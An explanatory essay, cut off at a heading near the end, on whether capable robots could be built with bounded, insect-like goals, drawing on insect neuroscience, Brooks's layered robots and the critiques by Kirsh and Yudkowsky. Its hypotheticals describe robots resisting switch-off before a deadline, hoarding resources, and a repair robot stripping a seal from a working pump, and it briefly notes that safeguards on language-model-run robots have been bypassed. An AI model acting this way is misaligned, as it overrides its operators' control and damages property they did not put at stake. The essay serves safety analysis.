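# Can highly competent robots and other embodied agents be built with limited, insect-like goals?

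## What bounded goals are, and why insects are the test case

Insects forage, navigate, build nests and raise young with very small brains. A honeybee worker learns the colours and scents of flowers and flies to and from them over several kilometres. Its brain takes up about one cubic millimetre (Pfeffer and Wolf, *Arthropod spatial cognition*, 2020). Like a robot, a bee is an embodied agent, one that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. It shows no sign of broad ambition, but it has a good deal of practical competence, meaning reliable success at physical tasks. This competence is wider when it covers more kinds of task and more conditions.

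The combination interests people who work on AI safety because the machine they fear is both competent and ambitious. The best-known form of this fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue certain instrumental subgoals, such as self-preservation, resources, better technology and self-improvement, because these help with so many goals. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) argues that the thesis leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from such subgoals, and which pursue them even when the outcome is extreme. A small goal therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. For example, a robot whose only goal is to clear a table by six o'clock has little reason to acquire extra resources, but it may have some reason to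 stay switched on until six.

If insects show that an animal can do many things well while having only small goals, engineers have some reason to think they could build useful robots to which the argument barely applies. Whether insects show this depends a good deal on what counts as a small goal.

### Five bounds, shown on a foraging bee

A bounded goal is limited in scope, time, place or amount, and has a condition under which the agent stops. The agent may also be unable to form new goals, which is a limit on the agent more than on the goal. A honeybee on a foraging trip shows all of these limits, some more clearly than others.

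A goal's scope is the range of things it concerns. *mKast is dispensable for normal development and sexual maturation*, a study of a honeybee gene, describes how younger workers in a hive clean and nurse the brood while older ones go out for nectar and pollen. Most of what a forager flies past is irrelevant to its task.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences. A foraging bee's horizon is longer than a reflex would need. *Phenomenal interface theory*, a paper on simple forms of consciousness, points out that bees connect a long flight and a particular way of handling a flower with the nectar they get only at the end. This doesn't require a horizon beyond the trip. The honey may feed the colony in winter, months after a summer forager has died, but that need not affect what the bee does.

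An insect's goals can be bounded in place and still cover a large area. Honeybees memorise flower patches several kilometres from the hive, according to Kamata, Kubo and Kohno (2025), in *Analysis of molecular and cellular bases of honey bee mushroom body development*. Their territory is centred on the hive and limited by how far they can fly.

The bee is a less reassuring model for limiting the total amount a robot collects. A forager carries nectar in its crop, a pouch in the gut, and flies home when it has a load. This limits each trip, but there is no obvious limit on the total. The bee goes out again, and a colony with flowers nearby and empty comb will store far more honey than it immediately needs, which makes beekeeping possible. If an engineer copied only the limit on each trip, the robot would stop often but keep starting new trips indefinitely.

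The last bound is the inability to form new goals. A bee can learn a new flower, a new route or a new way into a blossom, but these are new targets and means for a goal it already had. The move from nursing to foraging looks more like a change of goal, but it follows a schedule that workers share and did not devise. People can form new goals. Ngo observes that some aspire to influence the world over centuries, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about events that far off. This bound probably matters most for safety, because an agent that can form new goals may form some that lack the other bounds.

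A goal can also be bounded in some respects but not others. A thermostat controls only the temperature of one room, but it does so indefinitely. Calling an agent "limited" is therefore not very informative unless one says in which respect.

### Small goals are not the same as simple thinking

Limits on goals differ from limits on the thinking that serves them. Open-ended planning is a search over possible action sequences for any goal, with no fixed limit on their length or on the means the agent considers. A world model is an internal representation that lets an agent predict what its actions would lead to. An agent can have a lot of either and still have a small goal. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of move sequences for the sake of a goal that ended at the edge of the board. (Its search was deep but not open-ended, because it could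 consider nothing except legal chess moves.)

A comparison in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, helps to separate what an agent knows from what it wants. Alice, new in town, memorises the turns to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth memorises a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. The comparison is meant to explain generality and doesn't specify either driver's goals, so Beth may want only groceries even if Alice wants to own the town.

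Conversely, Ngo can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer but have none of the traits that make an agent goal-directed. Agents with short horizons can also have large effects if there are enough of them. Ngo remarks that humans conquered the planet without anyone planning over centuries. It was enough that many individuals each extended their influence a little, with a slightly better tool or a slightly longer journey.

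For such reasons Ngo treats agency as a bundle of six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, choosing by consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. A calculator probably has none of them. A satnav that reroutes drivers around congestion chooses by consequences to a small extent. Scale covers the bee's limits of horizon and place, and an insect plausibly ranks low on it. Where an insect ranks on planning and flexibility is much more open to dispute, even though "sphexish", a word for rigidly routine behaviour, comes from the name of a digger wasp.

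### What an agent is for, and what it pursues

Earlier in the argument, Ngo also uses insects to distinguish an agent's design objective from its own goal. The design objective is what evolution, training or an engineer selected the agent to do well at, while the goal is what the agent itself pursues. Insects can contribute to complex hierarchical societies only because evolution gave them the instincts to do so, and no insect needs to understand the society. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo applies the phrase to image classifiers as well, and probably to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the programs that learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a high level. Such systems can do well at their design objectives without understanding them.

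This distinction changes what an engineer could learn from insects. Storing honey for winter is part of the design objective, because selection favoured colonies that did it. If the forager has no goal that concerns winter, the colony's stores don't show that small goals can produce long-range competence by themselves. Evolution shaped the bees' behaviour to provide for winter over a very long time, and a robot maker would need a substitute for that process.

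An agent can also cause an effect without having that effect as a goal. Termites can ruin a house, for example, though no termite has a goal that concerns houses. Ngo describes an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society. Its design objective is to accumulate power, but the agent itself does not have that goal.

### A test for having a goal

Psychologists have a way to test whether an animal has a goal of its own. They call behaviour goal-directed when the animal chooses it because of the outcome it expects, so the behaviour changes when the outcome's value or the means of getting it changes. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard check, Adams and Dickinson's outcome devaluation test. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters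 then make the pellets worthless to the rats, either by letting them eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Back in the chamber, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets come.

The test withholds the pellets so that the rat can't learn, by pressing and tasting one, that pressing now brings food it dislikes. A rat that presses less from the outset must therefore be using two things it already has, the knowledge that pressing brings pellets and its present dislike of them. Rats do press less after moderate training. After extensive training, rats that looked no different before the test keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists then call the behaviour a habit, which the surroundings trigger regardless of the result.

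Later versions of the test control for fullness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters fed each mouse for 45 minutes before testing, on one day with the flavour it had worked for and on another with a different flavour, so a full stomach alone could not explain a drop in pressing. A companion test, contingency degradation, weakens the link between action and reward without changing the reward's value. As described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the animal starts to receive the reward whether or not it acts, and a goal-directed animal then acts less.

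Passing the devaluation test is stronger evidence of goal-directed action than failing it is of habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that experimenters can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they devalue an outcome only weakly. This is a real concern with insects, since it is not easy to tell how much a bee still wants a food.

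People use the word "goal" much more loosely in everyday speech. They say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, and Dennett himself defends a disciplined version of this, the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals where doing so helps to predict it. The word can be used even more loosely in decision theory, where Ngo notes that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). In this loose sense insects obviously have limited goals, but saying so adds little to the observation that they do a limited range of things. In the psychologists' sense, it is an empirical question whether a given insect behaviour has a goal behind it at all.

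The test does not measure how large a goal is, since a rat working for one pellet passes it and so would a person seeking world domination. Being goal-directed can even limit behavior, because a rat that still cares about the outcome stops when it has had enough, whereas an overtrained rat no longer stops for that reason. A robot that acts from habit is therefore not automatically more limited than a robot with goals.

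### The insect brain in outline

An insect's brain consists of two optic lobes, which process visual input, and a central brain between them. A nerve cord in the body, the counterpart of the spinal cord, connects the brain with the legs and wings. Research on complex behaviour often focuses on two structures in the central brain. The mushroom bodies, one on each side, link sensory patterns to learned value, and *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* describes them as crucial for associative learning and memory. The central complex, on the midline, represents the insect's heading and helps to turn a goal direction into steering. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* lists its main tasks as representing orientation, representing goals, selecting among goals and directing movement, and adds that its layout has stayed much the same across all insects. In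 this literature, "goal" often means little more than a direction in which to head, so the use of the word is not evidence that the insect would pass a devaluation test.

Researchers know the wiring of one insect, the fruit fly, in great detail. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male, with 166,691 neurons.

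Figures for other insects are rougher. Pfeffer and Wolf give about 340,000 neurons for the housefly, 1.2 million for the cockroach and 810,000 for the honeybee worker, with some 340,000 of the honeybee's neurons in the mushroom bodies. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* records the older honeybee estimate of 960,000. Barrett and Godfrey's *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (2026) reports that females of the desert bee *Centris pallida* have an average of 1.44 million brain cells, including cells other than neurons, with about two thirds of the total in the optic lobes. The common remark that insects manage with a million neurons or fewer is a fair rule of thumb, but some insects have more.

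Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports an estimate of around 90,000 brain cells for a desert harvester ant. A fairy wasp has fewer than 10,000 neurons, yet it can fly, walk, mate, find a host and lay eggs. A human brain has as many neurons as roughly 100,000 bee brains, but Pfeffer and Wolf warn that absolute counts are a poor guide to cognitive power. Larger animals need more neurons to serve larger muscles and sense organs, and the way neurons connect also matters.

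### Why breadth has no agreed scale

Brain size, then, cannot measure breadth of competence, and no other measure is generally accepted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. On their account, an agent's general intelligence depends on how many different goals it can reach by using information, and in how many different environments. Measuring this would require sorting all tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. Every step involves choices, and for any scoring scheme, another that is about as plausible gives a very different answer. Humans do badly on some reasonable lists of tasks because they cannot, for example, hover in place or sense electric fields in water.

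An agent that can do everything another can, and more, is still broader on any weighting. But that doesn't settle how a bee compares with a person or a warehouse robot, because each can do things the other can't. The companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, even though it is easy to say that humans are more general than fruit flies. It recommends looking at how much an agent can learn rather than how much it knows. This choice of measure partly decides how general insects seem. They look impressive if we count the different things they do well, but may look much less so if we count what they can learn to do that their ancestors never did.

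There are three competing views of what insects show. The first is that many limited mechanisms, each with its own trigger and end point, can add up to wide competence in both bees and robots. The second is that insects do well only on problems evolution prepared them for, and that an agent competent enough to be of much use to people would also plan and have broad goals. The third is that an agent can be flexible, and can even plan, in pursuit of goals that stay limited. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how insects cope with problems they did not evolve to solve, whether simple circuits can explain their behavior, and how far insect-like robots have come. The rest is about whether wide competence requires an agent to model the world and plan, and whether a goal that starts out limited will stay that way.

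## The view that many limited mechanisms are enough

Since the mid-1980s, engineers have built robots on the idea that many limited mechanisms can add up to wide competence. The idea's best-known advocate is Rodney Brooks, who was then a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most mobile robots of the time followed a fixed sequence of steps. They sensed their surroundings, turned the readings into a model of the world, used the model to plan, and then carried out the plan, so they could do nothing until every step worked.

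Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the problem by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7, and proposed building a layer of control for each. An engineer would get the lowest layer working, leave it unchanged, and add the next one on top. The bottom three levels are avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. The upper ones include building maps, planning routes, reasoning about objects and making plans to change the world, but by 1986 Brooks had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. His case rests mostly on how much the low levels can do without the high ones.

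### How one layer overrides another

Each layer consists of small modules, which are simple machines with a handful of internal states. The modules send one another short messages over wires. They share no memory, and none of them acts as a central controller.

Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and one module treats every echo as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so an object half as far away pushes four times as hard. If the combined force is large enough, another module moves the robot in that direction. A separate module stops the robot when something is straight ahead. With only Level 0 running, the robot finds an open space and stays there until somebody approaches, then moves away, so two people could herd it through a doorway.

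Level 1 makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds. A second module, called Avoid, combines this heading with the push from level 0 and sends the result to the module that turns the robot, where it replaces level 0's command. Brooks calls this suppression. When a higher layer suppresses an input to a lower layer, it substitutes its own signal for a short, fixed time. A higher layer can also inhibit a module, which blocks the module's output without replacing it. The lower layer keeps computing throughout. If the higher layer fails or stops sending signals, the lower layer's commands get through again, so the robot loses some competence but can still avoid obstacles.

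Level 2 adds exploration. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks the wandering and starts a search for somewhere to go. Brooks meant to use cameras for this, but the vision software wasn't finished, so he substituted a sonar routine that usually picked the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan then sends headings towards that point until the robot's record of its own movements indicates that it is close enough. The headings pass through Avoid before reaching the wheels, so the robot still steers around obstacles while exploring.

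### One robot, one obstacle

Suppose the robot, which Brooks named Allen, is crossing a room towards a far corner when a person steps in front of it. The sonar picks up a strong echo from ahead. Avoid adds the resulting push to the heading from Pathplan, and Allen veers to one side. If the person is very close, the halting module stops the robot first. Pathplan works out a new heading using only a running total of Allen's movements, and receives no message about the person. Once Allen is past the person, the push fades, and the robot ends up near the corner.

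A sonar error sometimes gives Allen a target on the far side of a wall. Allen then drives towards the wall until the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly cancel. The remaining movement would take less than a second, and the Avoid module sends no command for movements that short, so the robot stands still. After a few seconds, the module that monitors idleness starts a new search, and Allen sets off somewhere else. The change of course comes from a timer, and no module represents the wall as standing between Allen and its target, though an onlooker might well say that Allen had tried to get through, given up and thought of another plan.

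In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) concluded from a family of such robots that "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors". Allen is an imperfect example, because its Pathplan module holds a target. The target is a goal only in the minimal sense of a place to head for, and it is well bounded, since the module stops on arrival. Allen could not pass the devaluation test, because nothing in the robot registers the value of reaching the corner.

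A later robot, Herbert, illustrates the claim better. It wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks, and its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. A laser system found can-shaped objects and steered the robot until its arm was lined up with one. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started a search when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then drew back. Herbert would therefore take a can that a person handed to it, although it had no routine for doing so. By later accounts Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of a complete run without a fault. It is good evidence that a robot can do a task with several stages without a plan, but not that it can do so dependably.

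Like the foraging bee, Herbert stopped after each load, but nothing in Brooks's description would have told it that it had collected enough cans.

### Whose goals these are

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, objects to the word "emerges". Allen avoids obstacles because its makers designed it to, and engineers adjusted such machines until they behaved as desired. Collecting cans was the goal of Herbert's designers at MIT, not of Herbert itself. This doesn't refute Brooks, whose claim was about what is inside the robot, but it does mean that a designer who assembles limited parts must already know fairly well what the whole should do.

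Müller's larger point concerns representation. In his most famous paper, *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot can behave intelligently without any explicit representation of the world or of its own intentions. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. Because the world is always complete and up to date, he reasoned, a robot does better to look at it often than to keep a copy. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a retrospective on his work, quotes his later correction to the many readers who thought he had ruled out all internal models. He allowed partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals.

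One of the MIT robots, Toto, did have a kind of map. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a spare module came to represent that landmark and formed links with the modules for neighbouring landmarks. When a person chose a destination by pressing a button, activity spread from the destination's module through the links and guided Toto from landmark to landmark, though no module worked out the whole route.

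Müller concludes that the real difference between Brooks and his rivals was that Brooks gave up central control, a single part of the system that gathers the information and decides what to do. On Müller's account, their robots do not differ in how much they represent, because the symbols in a conventional program mean something to its programmers but nothing to the machine. This reading is more useful for the question of limited goals, because a robot without central control can still contain maps and targets but has no obvious place for a broad goal that would govern everything it does.

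Giving up central control has drawbacks. Müller repeats three from a standard AI textbook: such robots fail when they must combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, their task is difficult to change, and their design becomes hard to understand as the modules multiply. In 1990, Brooks himself listed getting more than about a dozen behaviour modules to work together as an unsolved problem. A dozen is a small number for anyone who hopes to reach wide competence by adding modules. The difficulty of changing the task makes a robot less useful, but also harder to divert to some other purpose.

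Brooks had an evolutionary reason to expect his method to extend beyond insects. By his dates, single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old and insects are 450 million years old, while agriculture goes back 19,000 years and writing less than 5,000. Most of evolutionary time went into developing sensing, moving and reacting, and he infers that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once these are in place. He rejects the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and progress became fast once animals had them, because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his own. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh was among those who doubted that the method would extend from insects to people. If Brooks is right that reasoning is such a small addition, a later engineer could easily make it, which is a problem for anyone who wants insect-like robots to stay limited.

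### The argument from scarce resources

More recent supporters argue less from how minds work and more from what a small robot can carry. *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* (de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues, 2022) starts with the standard method of robot navigation, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a metric map of its surroundings while working out where it is on the map. This takes more computing than many onboard processors can supply, and de Croon and colleagues no longer expect better chips to close the gap soon. An insect's brain runs on a few milliwatts. They call the insect's approach parsimony, meaning solutions that use very few resources but still work in difficult surroundings.

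A robot's body can reduce the control and computation it needs. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition from the bottom up* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) describes an extreme case, a two-legged machine that walks down a slope with no motors, sensors or electronics. The lengths and weights of its legs are enough to produce its gait. The paper also describes a robot with an eye modelled on a housefly's, with facets denser at the front than at the sides. Nearby objects sweep across the side of a moving eye faster than across the front. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the same simple motion detector works across the whole eye and the robot can avoid obstacles with little computation. De Croon and colleagues describe the Smellicopter, a tiny drone that smells with live moth antennae. Its fins turn it to face the wind like a weathervane, so it needs no wind sensor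 to search upwind for the source of an odour.

Movement can also take the place of computation. On one theory of ant navigation, an ant that has lost its direction turns on the spot until it faces the most familiar view, then walks that way. Without turning, it would have to rotate a remembered scene in its head. Social insects and robot swarms divide a job among many simple individuals, so the work can continue if one is lost.

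Limited mechanisms can need far less memory and computing power. De Croon and colleagues cite a robot that followed outdoor routes of about 100 metres using insect-style view memory, which took up three megabytes per kilometre. A typical SLAM system needs hundreds of megabytes for a single room. But a metric map can be used for trips that nobody foresaw, as Beth's map of the town was, while a remembered route is closer to Alice's list of turns. In another of their examples, a swarm of tiny drones explored unknown spaces with only microcontrollers on board, partly because the designers accepted that the drones could navigate only back to base. These reductions come from requiring less of the robot, so they can't also count as evidence that it is broadly competent.

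De Croon and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most insect-inspired work had dealt with one task at a time, such as landing or avoiding obstacles, often in simplified surroundings. They also noted that no study had yet shown insect-inspired navigation working robustly over long distances in large, real environments. Their most compelling commercial example was the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which covered a floor by a random walk. They expect both insects and robots to benefit from extra processing when they have the resources for it, so they don't treat parsimony as a reason to avoid it.

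### Structure instead of scale

In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) compare the bee's brain with the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, which many groups now use to control robots. They attribute the bee's efficiency to its brain's structure. A transformer starts as a stack of near-identical blocks and must acquire any specialisation it needs by training on vast amounts of data. A bee's brain has specialised modules from the start, with many connections within each module and few between them. Each module exploits some regularity in the information it handles. For example, the bee has circuits laid out to match the pattern of polarised light around the sun, which give it a compass with little computation.

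They take the older count of 960,000 neurons as an upper limit for the bee and, based on the fruit fly, estimate that it has fewer than half a billion synapses. By comparison, the Llama 3.1 language models have between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Bees can fly without any practice and can navigate well after about twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive.

The comparison of training times unfairly favours the bee, because evolution has, as Marshall and Barron say, "pre-trained" animal brains on a planetary scale over some 600 million years. The twenty minutes cover only the time a bee needs to learn one neighbourhood with a brain that already suits the task. It would be fairer to compare that with the time needed to adapt an already trained robot to a new building. The comparison of sizes is also loose, since a language model stores a lot that no bee needs to know. The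 comparisons still support an important point, that a controller with the bee's range of skills can be very small, provided that engineers can copy the right structure from an animal that biologists only partly understand.

Marshall has a commercial interest in the answer, as a founder and shareholder of Opteran Technologies, a University of Sheffield spin-out that sells insect-inspired autonomy for robots. Barron is an unpaid member of its academic advisory board. Marshall also wrote the 2022 review with de Croon and two others. In the university's announcement of that review, he said he was confident that Opteran would deliver a complete autonomy system within the year. These ties are a reason to look for independent tests of the claim that insect-like designs outperform their rivals, though they don't make the biology wrong.

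Marshall and Barron credit insects with more representation than Brooks thought a simple creature needed. They hold that insects reason with "a form of elementary world model", a single coherent representation of the space around the animal, with the animal at its centre. Learning, instinct and the insect's present state, such as hunger, give each object in this space a value, and the differences in value and location determine what the insect does next. This may still be less than a full world model, because knowing where things are and what they are worth is not the same as predicting the results of an action. Hoffmann and Pfeifer do credit insects with prediction, through simple forward models that estimate the next sensation from the current one and a motor command.

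Supporters of this view also disagree about central control. In Marshall and Barron's account, the senses and memories converge on the central complex, which resolves competing goals and drives behaviour. That looks much like the centre that Brooks, on Müller's reading, wanted to do without. They still agree that specialised parts produce most of an agent's behaviour, and that none of these parts needs to search freely through possible plans.

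### What the view predicts

If this camp is right, robots should become more capable as engineers add specialised modules, without needing a general planner to coordinate them. Small onboard computers should be enough for tasks that now seem to need large ones. Damage should have limited effects, as when the robot Allen loses a higher layer and goes back to wandering. The view would be harder to defend if each new skill disrupted the old ones, or if robots built this way stayed good at only one task each while robots with large general networks kept adding new tasks.

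The safety prediction is that such robots would not arrive at instrumental subgoals by themselves. Herbert, for example, could not work out that more battery power would let it collect more cans. A builder can still put self-preservation in directly. Brooks wanted robots that could survive for weeks or months without human help, and these would need some way to keep themselves charged. If they had only fixed routines for this, they would protect their power supply only in the ways their builder had provided, and would not invent a new way to stop someone from unplugging them.

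Almost no one who holds this view makes this argument. Brooks argued that his robots were robust, cheap and easy to extend. He imagined a colony of tiny robots that would live on a television screen, draw power from its electron beam and do nothing except keep the glass clean. This goal is tightly bounded in scope and place, but he offered the idea as an example of what cheap robots might make possible. De Croon and colleagues argue for efficiency.

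Marshall and Barron come closer to making a claim about safety. They warn that a transformer's hallucinations could injure people once it controls a body, and note that researchers have already bypassed the safeguards on robots run by language models. They expect people would have to supervise such robots remotely or keep away from them. These concerns are about reliability and misuse, and even an entirely reliable robot could have a very broad goal. Hoffmann and Pfeifer do discuss safety, but they think more human-like cognition would make robots safer. In their view, purely reactive machines respond only to the present and can't learn from experience or predict what comes next.

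Another difficulty, which Brooks admits, is that nothing guarantees in advance what behaviour a set of simple modules will produce together. His smallest robot, Squirt, hid in dark corners and, when a noise was followed by a few minutes of silence, moved towards where the noise had come from. Over time this drew it towards wherever people were most active, although no module had that goal. This was harmless in a robot weighing 50 grams, but a heavier machine with the same two habits could be a hazard, and an engineer who checked each module for dangerous goals would not find one.

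## The view that wide competence brings planning and broad goals

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI draw nearly the opposite lesson from insects. They think that evolution dealt with the hard problems in advance for the bee, as an engineer did for a robot like Herbert, and that an agent without this help would need planning and broad goals. Different authors make the arguments for this view, and some of these arguments support only the weaker conclusion that an agent must be able to replan when something goes wrong.

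### The bee, the beaver and the dam

The best-known comparison is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short reference entry last revised in 2017. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has seen both can imagine a dam built like a honeycomb.

The argument starts from the premise that evolution fitted each animal's skills to its way of life. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky adds that beavers and bees didn't work out their crafts from scratch, so a beaver couldn't work out how to build a hive, and a bee couldn't work out how to build a dam. People, however, learn things their distant ancestors never encountered, such as driving and algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to them. It follows that the human brain has some way of learning that works across many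 domains. By definition, only this kind of learning counts as general in the argument, however many inherited skills an animal has.

If this is right, an engineer can learn little about how to build a general machine from a long list of things that bees can do, because evolution had to work out each skill separately. According to the same essay, evolution needs hundreds of generations to make any change at all and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Whatever a cat learns is also lost when the cat dies, while people pass on their skills in speech and writing.

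Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reply that people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. In their view, Carlsen is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

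This objection is weaker than it first seems. Yudkowsky already accepts that people are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively easier. Chess may even support his case, because Carlsen learned it without evolution having prepared anyone for it, while beavers can't play it at all. Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks and how many it can learn, which is close to Yudkowsky's measure. They also recommend world models as a way to plan and to transfer skills to new tasks. Their more useful point for anyone who wants limited machines is that people are very useful without being fully general, so a machine could be too.

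The comparison establishes nothing about goals, since an agent could learn as widely as Beth, the driver with the map, and still want only groceries. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in Daily Nous, four researchers have argued in *Nature* that today's AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If they are right, people can start to check whether broad goals came with that generality, which would be better evidence than a comparison with beavers. The comparison provides a little more evidence about planning, because imagining a honeycomb dam means thinking about something that doesn't yet exist.

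### What a robot can't find by looking

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), David Kirsh, one of Brooks's early critics, tried to work out how far an agent can get without this ability. The paper appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*. Kirsh thinks the real disagreement is about concepts. An agent with a concept can recognise what several things have in common and combine the concept with others, even in ways it has never met. For example, an agent with the concept of red can grasp that an apple or a pot of paint could be red. Kirsh does not insist that such an agent has anything like sentences inside it, so a neural network could have concepts.

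Kirsh agrees with Brooks that an agent can do a surprising amount without planning. The best example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can check on the spot whether a piece fits, and trying it in the gap often shows which corner matters. One correct placement never spoils another, so the player meets no dead ends and never has to look ahead. An agent can handle a task this way when it can perceive enough cues from where it is and no move that looks good now leads to harm it can't undo later.

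Kirsh lists five kinds of task that don't meet these conditions. An agent may have to predict what other agents will do, or prepare for something it can't yet sense. It may have to use information that doesn't come from its own point of view, such as a recipe or a piece of advice. It may have to solve a problem before it acts, such as estimating how much paper a parcel will need. Or it may have to produce something that its surroundings don't prompt, as in conversation or mime.

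Making tea for guests requires both kinds of control. A robot like Brooks's could probably do the pouring and stirring. Before that, someone has to count the guests and check that there are enough cups, biscuits, tea and water. Loading the tray also takes foresight, because the best place for a cup depends on what else has to go on the tray and how bumpy the trip to the sitting room will be.

Kirsh allows that an agent can take account of the future without representing it if something has tuned the agent to that future beforehand. A honeybee colony provides for winter this way. Insects can therefore manage some of the kinds of tasks on Kirsh's list, but only where the future is regular enough for evolution to have prepared them. This limit is close to Yudkowsky's first premise. Kirsh expects the same problem with learning. A robot that finds soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny round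 surface has learned nothing that will help it with a coffee cup.

Kirsh comes closest to discussing broad goals in his example of a household robot that makes midnight snacks. A simple robot could look in the fridge and choose whatever met its strongest need, so it would take a drink once it was no longer very hungry. People also consider taste, comfort and diet, and might turn down a dull breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. Kirsh concludes that a robot with many desires would have to weigh and reason about them, and would otherwise be little more than an insect. This is an argument for more complicated preferences, though, and a robot could weigh many preferences about a snack while still having only the small goal of making one.

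Much of Kirsh's argument is that it is hard to see how a robot without concepts could do these things. He admits that nobody will know how far perception alone can take a robot until someone builds one with hundreds of procedures triggered by cues. He also doesn't think that thoughtful action always means planning with a detailed world model, because people also remember similar cases, draw analogies or leave themselves reminders. The tasks on his list seem to require memory of absent things and some inference from it, which is more than a reactive policy offers but much less than open-ended planning.

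### A repair robot finds a part missing

Kirsh also gives the example of a radio repairman who, when the standard adjustments fail, has to reason about what is causing the fault. Imagining a robot in the same position makes it easier to see where a fixed routine fails.

Suppose a workshop robot replaces worn seals in water pumps. It opens the casing, removes the old seal, takes a new one from a bin, fits it, closes the casing and runs the pump to check for leaks. On one pump, it removes the old seal normally, but when it reaches for a new one, its gripper closes on nothing because the bin is empty.

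A completely sphexish robot would carry on without fitting a seal, close the casing and flood the bench. A better routine would check the gripper, then try again or stop. The builder can also add a rule that sends the robot to the storeroom whenever the bin is empty. That rule fails if the storeroom has run out too or has only the wrong size, or if the last seal has rolled under the bench. The builder could write a rule for each of these cases, but the robot would still have to know which rule applied, and it has sensed only that its gripper is empty.

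The routine therefore breaks down just after the third step, when the robot has to choose what to do next. The same failure can call for different remedies, and nothing at the bin indicates which one is right. Kirsh makes this point about Brooks's robots in general. The robot has to guess at a cause and test the guess, and the range of possible guesses is vast. He adds that a designer who managed to build in every guess would have used concepts to do it, and the robot would contain only the results.

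To repair a pump without the right seal at hand, a robot must know a few things that aren't in front of it. It must know that the seal is there to keep water in, so a seal from another model might work. It must also remember that there are seals elsewhere, and predict what will happen to the open pump if it leaves to fetch one. It can then replan by looking for another way to reach the same goal, a pump that doesn't leak. Its builder can still limit this search, for example by having the robot stop when the pump passes its test or after an hour of trying.

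None of this requires the robot to have a goal about other pumps or next week. But replanning lets the robot consider means that its builder never listed. It might take a seal from a working pump in the next room, breaking that pump even though its goal is as narrow as before. If its goal were to keep every pump in the building running indefinitely, it would also have a reason to hoard seals, an instrumental subgoal of the kind Bostrom described. The breadth would then come from the goal the builder chose, and replanning would only help the robot pursue that goal.

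The robot could also give up and call a person. Kirsh counts this as a kind of robustness, and thinks it better than clumsily trying to finish no matter what. Such a robot is less useful the more often it gets stuck.

### Long tasks and wanting

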